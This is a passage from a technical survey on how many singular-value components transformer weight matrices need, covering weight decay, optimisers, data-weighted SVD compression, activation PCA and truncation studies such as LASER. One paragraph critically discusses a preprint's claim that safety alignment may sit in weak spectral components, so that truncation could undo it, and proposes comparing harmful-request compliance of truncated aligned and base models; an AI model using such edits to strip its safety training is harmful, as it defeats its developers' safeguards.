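The number of components also depends on how the model was trained. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. This shrinks all singular values by the same proportion, so weight decay can change the measures in the first table only through its interaction with the rest of training.

For attention heads, that interaction has a known form. Weight decay acts separately on the two factors of a QK or OV matrix, and *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works out the effect on their product. Half the sum of the factors' squared weights is at least the sum of the product's singular values, with equality for the balanced factors that decay favours. For balanced factors of the earlier QK matrix with singular values 10 and 1, both quantities are 11.

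Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, weight decay closes the gap between the two quantities exponentially fast. The decay then acts as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. This penalty pushes down on weak and strong components with equal force, so the weak ones can reach zero. In a two-layer linear network with enough hidden units, they found that decay of strength λ lowers every singular value of the solution by λ and removes those that started below λ. If a single matrix replaces the two factors, the same decay shrinks the matrix without removing any components.

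Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large text collection, and measured the share of components needed to reach 95 percent of the sum of the singular values. This share fell for both QK and OV matrices as they increased weight decay on the attention layers. The best perplexity in their grid, 11.52, came from an attention decay of 0.1. With the same feed-forward decay, perplexity was 11.63 without attention decay and 11.58 with an attention decay of 0.25, so a moderate reduction in rank did not worsen perplexity. In Llama 2 7B the factors are nearly balanced, as the theory predicts for a model trained with weight decay.

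*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker effect, using the same measure on OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters. At the default decay of 0.1, the QK and OV matrices were both close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK matrices but barely changed that of the OV matrices. Heads are 128 wide, so even the halved rank leaves dozens of components per head.

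Some of the near-full rank might be left over from the random initialisation. With the batch size, learning rates and training length that Han and colleagues report for their shorter runs, about three quarters of each initial weight remains at a weight decay of 0.1, and about 4 percent at 1.0. But leftover noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the OV matrices also lose most of it at a decay of 1.0 and still keep nearly all their rank. The fully trained OLMo-2-1B, whose training used far more text, is also nearly full rank.

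The choice of measure also raises the count, because a threshold on the sum of singular values gives weak components a lot of influence. A threshold on energy, the sum of squared singular values, would give lower counts for the same heads.

Lower rank did not mean a worse model. Among the shorter OLMo-2 runs, a decay of 0.6 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, and a decay of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues describe the link between rank and adaptability only as a correlation.

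### Spectral weight decay

*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) describes a method for obtaining low rank directly. Instead of the usual proportional shrinkage, the method subtracts approximately the same small amount from every singular value of a weight matrix after each training step. Subtracting 1 from each singular value of the example gives 9, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. This removes two components and lowers the effective rank on raw values from 4.2 to 2.7.

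They tested the method on a Llama-style model with 257 million parameters, trained on educational web text. With a decay strength of 0.7, the mean effective rank of its weight matrices (on raw values, excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices) was lower by a factor of 2.17 than without decay, and the loss on held-out text was 1.10 percent higher. Two models that predict text almost equally well can thus differ more than twofold in the number of components, so an effective rank measured in one model is not a property of the task it learned.

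Andriianov and colleagues chose effective rank over stable rank because stable rank can stay near one when one singular value is much larger than the rest, even if many directions are active. In the example, subtracting 1 from each singular value removes a third of the components but only lowers the stable rank from 1.26 to 1.14, which supports their choice. They also report that effective rank predicted how far they could truncate a matrix before quality fell sharply. However, Xu found stable rank useful for predicting accuracy losses in Qwen3 and Gemma3 models.

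Lowering the rank is much harder once a model has been trained. Andriianov and colleagues applied their method during a short fine-tuning run to a 124-million-parameter model trained with ordinary decay. Reaching the same effective rank this way increased the loss substantially more than using the method from the start, and the decay had to be much stronger before the rank changed appreciably.

### The choice of optimiser

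The optimiser, the rule that turns training signals into weight changes, also affects the spectrum. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix as a whole and makes the singular values of every update roughly equal, so it strengthens weak directions as much as strong ones. This should produce flatter spectra, and several groups have found that it does.

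- *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found more evenly spread singular values with Muon throughout training and across random starts.
- *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports higher stable rank and higher entropy for query, key and value weights alike.
- *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) compared the two optimisers on a 124-million-parameter model over 5,000 steps. The entropy of the raw singular values was 0.38 higher on average with Muon, which corresponds to an effective rank about 1.5 times as high. In one reported case the effective ranks were 58.0 and 22.2.

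Andriianov and colleagues saw the same pattern with equal amounts of ordinary decay. They also found that lowering the rank raises the loss more with Muon than with Adam. Counts from older models trained with AdamW may therefore be too low for newer ones trained with Muon.

*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) argues against crediting Muon's success to its flatter spectra, because AdamW's weights collapse to low rank and the model still performs well. In the same study, AdamW produced weights of higher rank and a lower loss when the learning rate started small and rose gradually. Some matrices that started at zero were still gaining rank when AdamW training stopped, so the count can depend on the schedule and the length of training as well as on the optimizer.

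Garbers and Oh tested whether a trained spectrum is useful in itself. They started a 24-layer model from random weights, rescaled to imitate the sizes and singular values typical of trained models. After training, its perplexity on held-out text was 22.24, slightly worse than the 21.68 from ordinary random weights. Starting from the weights of a Chinese GPT-2 model, singular vectors included, also gave 21.68, and improved perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 51.9 to 49.4. They used one random seed, so the small differences may not be reliable. Still, the result fits a limitation of every measure in this section. Replacing all the singular vectors of a trained matrix with random ones would erase what the layer had learned without changing its stable rank, effective rank or energy counts.

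## Weighting the components by the inputs a layer receives

Suppose a layer has the weight matrix W = diag(10, 1) and its two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 0.01 and 100. The first component has 99 percent of the energy, so truncation to rank one keeps it and drops the second. But each component's output variance is its squared singular value times the variance of its input coordinate, which is 100 × 0.01 = 1 for the first component and 1 × 100 = 100 for the second. The second component therefore produces about 99 percent of the output variance and would nearly suffice on its own, but truncation by singular value drops it.

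### Deriving the weighted decomposition

The goal is a matrix W′ of rank k with the smallest expected squared output error, E‖(W − W′)x‖². The earlier formula for the error on actual inputs, tr((W − W′) C (W − W′)ᵀ), applies here with C = E[xxᵀ], an average with no means subtracted. Splitting C into two equal factors gives

E‖(W − W′)x‖² = ‖(W − W′)C^½‖²,

where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C, and the last norm is the Frobenius norm. The task is now to find the rank-k matrix closest to WC^½, and by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem that is the truncated SVD of WC^½. Multiplying the result by the inverse of C^½ gives the replacement for W. The expected squared error is the sum of the squared singular values dropped.

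In the example, C^½ = diag(0.1, 10), so WC^½ = diag(1, 10). The second component now ranks first, with 99 percent of the output energy, and truncating to rank one gives W′ = diag(0, 1).

The terms of this data-weighted decomposition have perpendicular output directions, but their input directions are generally not perpendicular, as *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) points out. The amounts that two different terms write are uncorrelated, meaning their product averages to zero over real inputs.

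Parkina and Rakhuba (2025), in *COALA*, prove that the best rank-k replacement for W can be written more simply as W′ = UₖUₖᵀW, where the columns of Uₖ are the k strongest directions of the layer's recorded outputs. Using W′ is equivalent to computing the full output and keeping only the part along those k directions.

Weighting by the inputs can give a very different approximation from plain truncation. *DRONE* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced an early method of this kind, gives the example of a five-by-five matrix of full rank whose inputs all lie in one plane. A rank-two matrix reproduces every output exactly, even though it is a poor approximation of the original matrix.

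### Running it on a real layer

1. Choose text that represents the use in question, and set some of it aside for the last step. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, use 256 samples from WikiText-2. *A3* (2025) uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from SlimPajama, a broader collection, which gives about 262,000 input vectors. There must be more vectors than input dimensions, and preferably many more, because tokens in the same text are correlated.
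2. Run the original model, record the vectors that enter the matrix, and average xxᵀ over them to get C. *A3* runs the model in 16-bit numbers but keeps this running total in 64-bit.
3. Decide whether to subtract the mean input μ first. If the replacement can have its own bias, centring is better, since adding (W − W′)μ to the bias restores the average output at no cost in rank. If the bias has to stay as it is, use the uncentred C.
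4. Decompose WC^½ and find the smallest k that reaches the chosen share of output energy.
5. On the text set aside, compute ‖(W − W′)X‖²/‖WX‖², the share of squared output lost. Repeat this on a different kind of text.

The fourth step can be inaccurate when the inputs hardly vary along some directions, because C is then nearly singular and inverting it magnifies rounding errors. Parkina and Rakhuba tested this on a query matrix of a small LLaMA3 model with 64 samples. Two standard ways of factoring C, used in SVD-LLM and *SVD-LLM V2* (2025), gave large errors that did not depend on the rank. Their own method factors the recorded inputs directly by QR decomposition, without forming C, and can process them in chunks. On LLaMA3-8B it took half as long as SVD-LLM.

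When data are scarce, they also add a penalty μ‖W − W′‖² to the objective, where μ sets the penalty's strength. This is equivalent to adding μ times the identity matrix to C. As μ increases from zero, the result moves from the weighted decomposition towards the plain, unweighted SVD.

The fifth step matters because the weights come from a sample. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed 20 percent of LLaMA-7B's parameters, perplexity on WikiText-2, the source of their calibration text, rose from 5.68 to 7.94. On C4, a collection of web pages, it more than doubled, from 7.34 to 15.84. Part of the larger increase on C4 probably comes from fitting the decomposition to WikiText-2.

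### What the weighting is worth, and what came next

At the same 20 percent reduction, plain SVD gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 20,061 on WikiText-2, which means the model no longer worked. Removing 20 percent of a square matrix's parameters requires dropping 60 percent of its components, so which ones are dropped matters a great deal.

An intermediate method, ASVD, scales each input coordinate by its average absolute value before the SVD, and reached a perplexity of 11.14. It ignores correlations between coordinates, so its singular values don't match the output error. In an example from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, dropping an ASVD component with singular value 0.1 causes an error of 1.1, while dropping one with singular value 0.9 causes an error of 0.7. With the full matrix C, the error from dropping one component equals its singular value.

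Later methods mostly keep this calculation but change what goes into it. In *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs*, Odema, De Micheli and colleagues (2026) point out that truncating early layers changes the inputs of later ones. When they compressed Llama-3.2-3B, the squared error in the calibration vectors had grown to 27 percent of their squared length by the end of the model. They therefore collect each layer's inputs after compressing the layers before it. *LACE-SVD* (2026) also corrects for accumulated error, and *GA-SVD* (2026) takes its statistics from text that a first compressed version of the model generates. The original inputs are the right ones for counting the components of one layer in an otherwise intact model, so these changes aren't needed there.

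Other successors weight the layer's outputs as well as its inputs, because the rest of the model is more sensitive to some output errors than to others. *SAFE-SVD* (Hong, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a full derivation, which approximates the change in loss from an output error Δz as ½E[ΔzᵀFΔz], where F = E[ggᵀ] and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If F is written as LᵀL and earlier layers are unchanged, the matrix to decompose becomes LWC^½.

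Also weighting output errors by how much they affect the loss can reverse the order of the components again. If the loss in the opening example were 1,000 times as sensitive to squared errors in the first output coordinate as in the second, the first component would account for 91 percent of the predicted loss. Hong and colleagues tested their method on models of physical systems. *IO-SVD* (2026) applies a similar double weighting to language models, using an approximation to the KL divergence.

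*Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports matching SVD-LLM on LLaMA-7B with about 90 percent less calibration data. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) selects a rank for each prompt and argues against the usual practice of using one fixed rank for all inputs.

Even when the components are weighted well, decomposing each matrix separately reduces accuracy. In the comparison by Odema and colleagues, a 15 percent reduction with SVD-LLM lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on five tasks from 74.0 to 57.8 percent. UniQL, which handles related matrices together and varies the rank across blocks, kept it at 70.6 percent.

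### Decomposing activations instead of weights

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the mean from the vectors, stacks them into a matrix and takes its SVD. The squared singular values, divided by the number of vectors, are the variances along the principal directions.

PCA of a layer's inputs ignores the weights. In the opening example it puts 99.99 percent of the variance in the second coordinate, and it would do the same if W were diag(10, 0), which discards that coordinate. PCA of the outputs does reflect the weights. For a single matrix, it finds the same output directions as the data-weighted decomposition with centred inputs. It also works for a whole attention or MLP layer, but there it gives only the directions the layer writes along, not the inputs that cause it to write along them.

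Yu and Wu (2023) made the contrast well known with the subtitle of *Compressing Transformers*, "Features Are Low-Rank, but Weights Are Not!", where "features" means activations. Their main evidence came from running DeiT-B, an image classifier, on the ImageNet validation images. In the two matrices they examined per block, capturing 90 percent of the energy took a smaller share of the directions for the outputs than for the inputs or the weights. When they removed a fifth of the parameters from a 247-million-parameter language model, perplexity rose from 18.66 to 22.55 with output PCA and to 29.76 with plain SVD.

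*Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and *Lillama* (2024) reported the same contrast in larger language models. But *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) describes embedded text and images as high-rank, unlike embedded time series. Different tolerances may explain part of this disagreement, since a set of activations can have 90 percent of its energy in a few directions and still vary measurably in every direction. The result also depends on which activations one measures.

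### Attention outputs

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of activation in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded 10 million vectors of each kind on SlimPajama, subtracted the mean, and excluded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average.

| Measure (share of 4,096 dimensions) | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
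|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Effective rank, raw values | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Directions that recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the last row, they set the activation to zero, then replaced it with its projection onto the top directions and measured how much of the damage this undid. The sample was large enough that five runs on different text gave effective ranks that varied by only about 0.4 around a mean of 2,523.

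Attention outputs are therefore more concentrated than MLP outputs, but they are low-rank only in a relative sense, since recovering 99 percent of the loss still takes about 1,600 directions. The first row of the table also counts directions that contribute very little variance, because a singular value at 1 percent of the largest corresponds to only 0.01 percent of the largest variance.

Attention outputs also had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. They rank less reliably below the residual stream. In the middle of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for attention outputs and 990 for the residual stream, and Qwen3-8B showed the same reversal on computer code.

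Part of the explanation is the output projection W_O, which maps the heads' combined results into the residual stream. The variance of the output along any direction is the product of how much the head results vary along the corresponding direction and how strongly W_O scales it. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that the head results largely determine the strongest output directions, while W_O mainly causes the decline in variance among the weak ones. They suggest that the heads write to overlapping subspaces. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads of width 128 could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if no two of them overlapped.

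The shape of the output matrix could also contribute to the difference between attention and MLP outputs. In the random-matrix baseline, a square matrix has an effective rank of 81 percent of its width, so multiplying even perfectly uniform head results by such a matrix would reduce their effective rank to that level. The MLP's output matrix is 4,096 by 14,336, and for a random matrix of that shape the figure is about 96 percent. The two outputs should therefore differ somewhat even without any learning, though the measured difference is larger.

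### Attention scores on real text

The same question arises for the QK matrix. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, compared the singular values of each head's QK matrix with those of the scores the head produces on text. The texts were five passages of 256 tokens from Project Gutenberg, by authors including Dickens and Darwin. Lee subtracted each query's average score, which softmax ignores, and counted the components needed for 90 percent of the energy. These are the medians over all heads:

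| Model | Head width | QK matrix | Scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

The learned matrices have nearly flat spectra, while the scores are concentrated in a few components. Lee writes that doubling the head width roughly doubles the number of components counted from the matrices alone and leaves the number counted on text at 10 to 11. Only the three models with heads of width 128 fall in that range. Between the two LLaMA models, the count from the matrices did double, but the count on text also rose, from 8 to 11.

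The small component counts depend on how much error is tolerated. Reaching 99 percent of the energy takes 18 to 40 components. Softmax also magnifies some of the error from omitting components. With 10 components, the absolute differences in a token's attention weights added up to between 0.31 and 0.46 (medians for the five models), so roughly 15 to 23 percent of its attention went to the wrong tokens. With 40 components, 3 to 7 percent of its attention did.

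Nor do these results show that each head has about 11 components that matter in general. Lee decomposed the scores for each passage separately, so the components can be different for every text. Lee concludes that no fixed low-rank projection can work, because the QK spectrum is flat. But a flat spectrum doesn't imply this, for the same reason that a steep one failed to identify the important component in the opening example. The relevant matrix is C^½W_QᵀW_KC^½, with C averaged over many texts, which weights the query side and the key side by real inputs. If its spectrum were steep, a fixed projection could work despite the flat QK spectrum. (For the four models with rotary encoding, the effect of distance would complicate this.)

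*The Entropic Bound for Transformers* (Yoon, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on the QK matrix alone. In synthetic tasks that required mixing tokens the same way for every input, attention without softmax failed even with a full-rank QK matrix, because its mixing depends on the input.

### Outlier features

A few coordinates of the residual stream can have far larger variance than the rest. If one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and each of the others has a variance of 1, the first principal direction accounts for 93 percent of the variance. The other 767 directions could still carry almost everything that distinguishes one token from another.

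The most extreme values, called massive activations, occur on only a few tokens, usually including the first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the largest squared singular value of the uncentred activation matrix is at least the squared length of the first token's vector. The matrix's total energy is the sum of the squared lengths of all its token vectors. With 1,000 tokens, if the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, one component has at least 99.9 percent of the energy, even if the other 999 vectors point in completely different directions.

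Real models come close to this. Across models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the spectrum collapsed towards one component in the middle blocks, at the same point where the first token's vector became extremely long. When the first block's MLP contribution to that token was removed in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy of the squared singular values stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. So the apparent simplicity of these middle blocks came largely from one token.

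The component count also depends on where one records the vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single block, so the count can change sharply from one block to the next. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that normalisation turns the tokens with massive activations into nearly constant vectors with few active coordinates. The extreme length these tokens have in the residual stream therefore does not reach the next weight matrix.

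To see how much preprocessing can matter, suppose 1,000 tokens have 100 uncorrelated coordinates. One coordinate always equals 10. The others average zero, one with a variance of 100 and the remaining 98 with a variance of 1. These means and variances exclude one outlier, the first token's value of 3,000 in one of the 98.

| Preprocessing | Components for 90% of the energy |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
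| Subtract the mean | 1 |
| Drop the first token | 71 |
| Drop the first token and subtract the mean | 80 |
| Also rescale every varying coordinate to variance 1 | 90 |

Subtracting the mean removes the constant coordinate but hardly affects the first token, because one token barely shifts the mean. Dropping the first token makes sense if the component count is meant to describe ordinary tokens, but the model still depends on that token, because many heads attend to it when they contribute little to the output. Rescaling the coordinates is harder to justify if the aim is to reproduce a layer's output, because the next matrix receives them at their actual sizes.

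## Truncating the weights and rerunning the model

The counts so far come from singular values, weighted or unweighted, and from recorded activations. None of them shows how the model would behave with fewer components. Testing that requires deleting components from a matrix, putting the matrix back and rerunning the model. A set of components is behaviourally sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the model's outputs within a stated tolerance on stated data.

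### The test and its controls

1. Choose one matrix and an order for its components, either by singular value or by a data-weighted score. Fix the text and the tolerance in advance, for instance a KL divergence of at most 0.01 on 100,000 tokens of web text that played no part in the ranking.
2. Run the original model on the text and store its predictions.
3. For k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to full rank, replace the matrix with its first k components and run the model again.
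4. Plot perplexity, KL divergence and accuracy on any task of interest against k.
5. Repeat with k components drawn at random, several times, and with the last k.
6. Truncate every matrix of that type in all layers together, and then every matrix in the model.

The two ends of the sweep are checks. At full rank, the model should behave exactly as before. If it doesn't, the replacement has a bug, such as the change of basis that breaks rotary encoding. At k = 0, the matrix is set to zero. If that hardly changes the model, a count of five is little evidence of how complicated the matrix is, because zero components are nearly enough. The curves can also rise and fall as k increases, so the count should be the smallest k such that k and all larger values pass.

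The three measures often give conflicting results. Across compressed Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, Xu found that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so an edit can make every answer less likely without changing accuracy, or swap two nearly tied answers, which can change accuracy with little effect on perplexity.

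The top-k run will usually beat the random and bottom-k runs simply because it keeps larger components. In the earlier spectrum of 10, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the top two components hold 92 percent of the energy, two random ones hold a third on average, and the bottom two hold 1.6 percent. The comparison is most informative when the top-k run doesn't win, because the singular values are then a poor guide to importance in that matrix.

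Keeping only a set of components tests whether the set is sufficient, which is also different from deleting it to test whether it is necessary. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, both look unimportant when deleted one at a time, even though deleting both breaks the model.

### LASER

The best-known truncation result comes from LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), a 2023 method by Sharma and colleagues that truncates one weight matrix and leaves the rest of the model alone. This is the result from the opening section, in which GPT-J's accuracy on factual questions from the CounterFact dataset nearly doubled while its perplexity rose slightly.

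For counting components, how much can be deleted matters more than the improvement that drew attention. Truncating a single matrix often did no apparent damage until well over 90 percent of its components were gone. Large reductions to attention matrices did little harm but also brought little improvement. Truncating MLP matrices hurt the model in the early blocks and improved it from about block 20 of 28 onward.

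The best edit for CounterFact kept 1 percent of the 4,096 components of W_in in the last block, or about 40. (One caption in the paper gives the rank as 4, which doesn't match the percentage.) The MLP matrices that benefited from truncation had effective ranks, computed from the raw singular values, far above the ranks that worked best, so effective rank would not have predicted a count of 40.

But the figure of 40 components came from a search on CounterFact itself. The standard search tried both MLP matrices in every block at seven ranks, or 392 candidates for GPT-J, and the CounterFact search was finer still. Sharma and colleagues chose the best edit on 20 percent of the questions and measured it on the other 80 percent. This protects against overfitting to particular questions, but the edit is still tailored to CounterFact. The best edit for checking claims was in block 24, while the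 best for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was in block 7 and kept 80 percent of the components. So about 40 components of one matrix are enough for CounterFact questions when the rest of GPT-J is intact, but that number shouldn't be read as a property of the layer.

Results on other tasks varied. GPT-J's accuracy went from 19.6 to 19.5 percent on HotPotQA, which has harder open-ended questions, and from 54.9 to 55.6 percent on TruthfulQA. Several of the large gains came from tasks with only two possible answers, where an edit can raise accuracy just by making the model give one answer more often. On one such reasoning task, RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored exactly 37.1 percent before truncation, as they would if each gave the same label to every question. Always giving the other label would score 62.9 percent. Llama 2 rose from 44.8 to 63.4 percent on this task, which is close to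 that score, so its gain may have little to do with better reasoning. This objection doesn't apply to CounterFact, where the answer can be any word.

### Why deleting components might help

Sharma and colleagues hypothesise that a matrix can encode several conflicting answers, which together produce a generic word when all components are active. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation, the original model mostly produced common words such as "the". When they kept only the weak components, the model output either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind. In their illustration, the strong components complete "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" with "Dutch", the weak ones with "French", and the full matrix with "the". Most of the facts that truncation recovered appear rarely in the training data.

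They describe the evidence about the weak components as anecdotal. In one of their controls, setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without any SVD, improved accuracy in a similar way, so the interference is probably not specific to weak spectral components. In another, removing a layer completely could beat keeping its full matrix, although truncation did better than either. Part of the gain may therefore come from weakening a layer that does net harm on these questions.

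Later work has tested whether weak components are mostly noise, which is the more general idea behind LASER. In several matrices they are not.

### Deleting one tenth of the components at a time

Ordinary truncation always deletes the weakest components first, so it gives no comparison between them and components from the middle of the spectrum. Staats and colleagues made that comparison in Pythia-410M. They ranked each matrix's components by singular value and split them into ten groups of about 102. Then they deleted one group from every matrix of one type, such as all the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

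Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity considerably for every matrix type. In query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values did steadily less damage. Attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In both MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle. Staats and colleagues relate this to the Marchenko–Pastur law in the final version, published at NeurIPS in 2025. Deleting singular values above or below the range the law predicts for a random matrix raised perplexity far more than deleting values inside it.

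Such weak components may matter because they act on strong input directions. A large random matrix of W_in's shape, 4,096 by 1,024, has no singular values near zero, so training can turn down a strong input direction by shrinking its singular value below the rest. Real inputs can still be strong enough along that direction for its component to produce a larger output than components with larger singular values, as in the data-weighting example. The measurements fit this explanation, since the input directions of the unusually small singular values overlapped with the main directions of the layer's real inputs.

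Cancedda (2024) found that signals along the embedding matrices' weakest directions, those with the smallest singular values, were responsible for attention sinks, the tokens that many heads attend to when their output would add little. Suppressing large parts of the spectrum did little harm to the model's predictions as long as the sinks were preserved.

Staats and colleagues found that the weakest tenth of the components matters in MLP matrices, yet LASER removed over 90 percent of the components from one MLP matrix in GPT-J without lowering the model's score on factual questions. The results may differ because the tests used different models, data and measures, and changed different numbers of matrices. Staats and colleagues edited all 24 blocks of their model and scored how well it predicted ordinary text. GPT-J also got slightly worse at this after LASER's edit.

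A deletion test can also exaggerate how much a layer has learned. In the early preprint, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5 percent accuracy and the frozen one 46 percent. In both networks, they then removed components holding 80 percent of the sum of the singular values in those two layers. Accuracy fell to 50 percent in the normal network and to random guessing in the frozen one. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had adapted to their exact outputs, so a layer that needs many components isn't necessarily doing anything complicated.

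### Before or after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also tried to reconcile LASER with a 2022 compression study by Hsu and colleagues, which found small singular values important. Hsu and colleagues had fine-tuned their models before truncating them, while LASER involved no fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues compared truncating BERT before and after fine-tuning, using BoolQ. In each case, they deleted one tenth of the components from every matrix except the embeddings.

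Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the spread across five random seeds, but deleting the smallest tenth after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply. The preprint concludes that small singular values become important only after fine-tuning.

That conclusion is too strong. When components are deleted first, fine-tuning can repair the damage, so the components may have mattered before fine-tuning but been replaceable. Also, in the Pythia experiment in the same preprint, the weakest tenth of the MLP components mattered in a model that had not been fine-tuned. Staats and colleagues claim less in the NeurIPS version, reporting only that the weakest tenth can rank third in importance among the ten groups in a fine-tuned model. The order of deletion and fine-tuning could still explain some of the disagreement between LASER and Hsu and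 colleagues, but so could the choice of matrix, task and measure.

The effect of truncation after fine-tuning may also depend on how long the fine-tuning lasted. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning* found that the smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning and less so after longer training, though this is weak evidence from a small project on DistilBERT.

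The preprint's claims about alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developers' intentions, go furthest beyond its experiments. It suggests that alignment may depend on small singular values, so that truncating an aligned model could undo its alignment, and that LASER's gains may come from removing alignment that hurts reasoning. But Staats and colleagues tested no aligned model. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes/no questions, which is a different kind of training, and GPT-J, the source of LASER's headline result, had no alignment training to remove. The abstract of the NeurIPS version omits alignment. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, cites the study as showing that removing small singular values raises perplexity "especially after alignment or downstream fine-tuning", although the preprint measured perplexity only in a model that had undergone neither.

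One could easily test whether safety training sits in weak components by truncating an aligned model and its base version to the same ranks and comparing how often each complies with harmful requests.

### Transformers that learned arithmetic

The strongest apparent case against truncation comes from models that learned exact algorithms. In February 2026, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* reported on small transformers trained to do three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97). They had two or four blocks, widths of 128 or 256, and between 315,000 and 2.2 million parameters. The trained models all averaged above 97 percent accuracy, compared with about 1 percent for chance.

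Keeping 50 components per matrix retained about 88 percent of the energy but left accuracy at chance. Accuracy recovered only with 80 to 100 components or more. The test truncated every matrix in the transformer blocks at once but left the embeddings and output layers intact. It truncated the change in each matrix since the start of training, ΔW = W_final − W_start, rather than the final weights.

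Results at rank 64 depended heavily on weight decay:

| Model | Accuracy at rank 64, weight decay 0.1 | Accuracy at rank 64, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, width 128 | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| Four blocks, width 128 | 86.9% | 3.3% |
| Four blocks, width 256 | 74.2% | 8.2% |

Yet the energy was spread over the components almost identically at both settings. The study concludes that learned algorithms use the full rank of each matrix and that weight decay moves essential information into the weak components.

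A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the experiment measures changes from a random start. With the reported learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.1 multiplies every weight by 0.9999 at each step. The smallest model took about 157,000 steps to learn the tasks at this setting, after which less than a millionth of the starting weights would remain. The change ΔW must then contain −W_start, a random matrix of full rank, to cancel the starting weights. Truncating ΔW and adding it back to W_start leaves part of W_start in place. Some of the 80 to 100 components may do nothing except remove W_start.

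The other results fit this explanation. In the models of width 128, capturing 90 percent of the energy of ΔW took 50 to 52 percent of the components, and a random square matrix needs 51 percent. Stronger weight decay tends to leave smaller final weights, which the leftover noise would swamp more easily, so accuracy at rank 64 should fall. Truncating W_final directly would show how many components the algorithm itself needs. Until someone does that, the study is good evidence that 88 percent of the energy can be far too little, but weak evidence that the learned algorithm is full-rank.

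The study also found that three to five directions in the space of all the weights, taken from the models' path through training, usually restored more than 90 percent accuracy. Each direction changes every matrix at once and can have full rank in all of them. The directions therefore summarize the training run without reducing the number of spectral components in any layer.

### Layers that tolerate truncation and layers that don't

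The same truncation rule can be harmless in some layers of a model and do severe damage in others. In October 2026, Sanyal and colleagues scored each head's QK components by multiplying the singular value by the geometric mean of the variances of real tokens along the component's query and key directions. They then kept the smallest set of components that held a chosen share of the total score.

RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned to find answers in passages, has 12 attention layers with heads of width 64. Keeping 70 percent of the total score in the last four layers, which the method flagged as redundant, left an average of 29 components per head. F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell from 83.01 to 82.85. Applying the same rule to the first four layers gave 77.06, and applying it to the middle four gave 52.23. The largest contrast was in MiniLM, a smaller model, on questions about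 news articles, where F1 was 55.58 after truncating the flagged layers and 5.94 after truncating others.

The rule fixes the share of the score, so the number of components kept varies between layers and these results do not compare layers at equal rank. In the image classifier ViT-B, for example, truncating the flagged layers saved 0.76 percent of the model's computation and left accuracy at 77.94 percent. Truncating the first three layers saved 2.47 percent and left accuracy at 77.22 percent. Because the rule removed about three times as much computation from the first three layers for almost the same accuracy, it is hard to call the flagged layers more redundant. But the last three layers are more sensitive, since truncating them saved only 0.62 percent and reduced accuracy to 71.63 percent.

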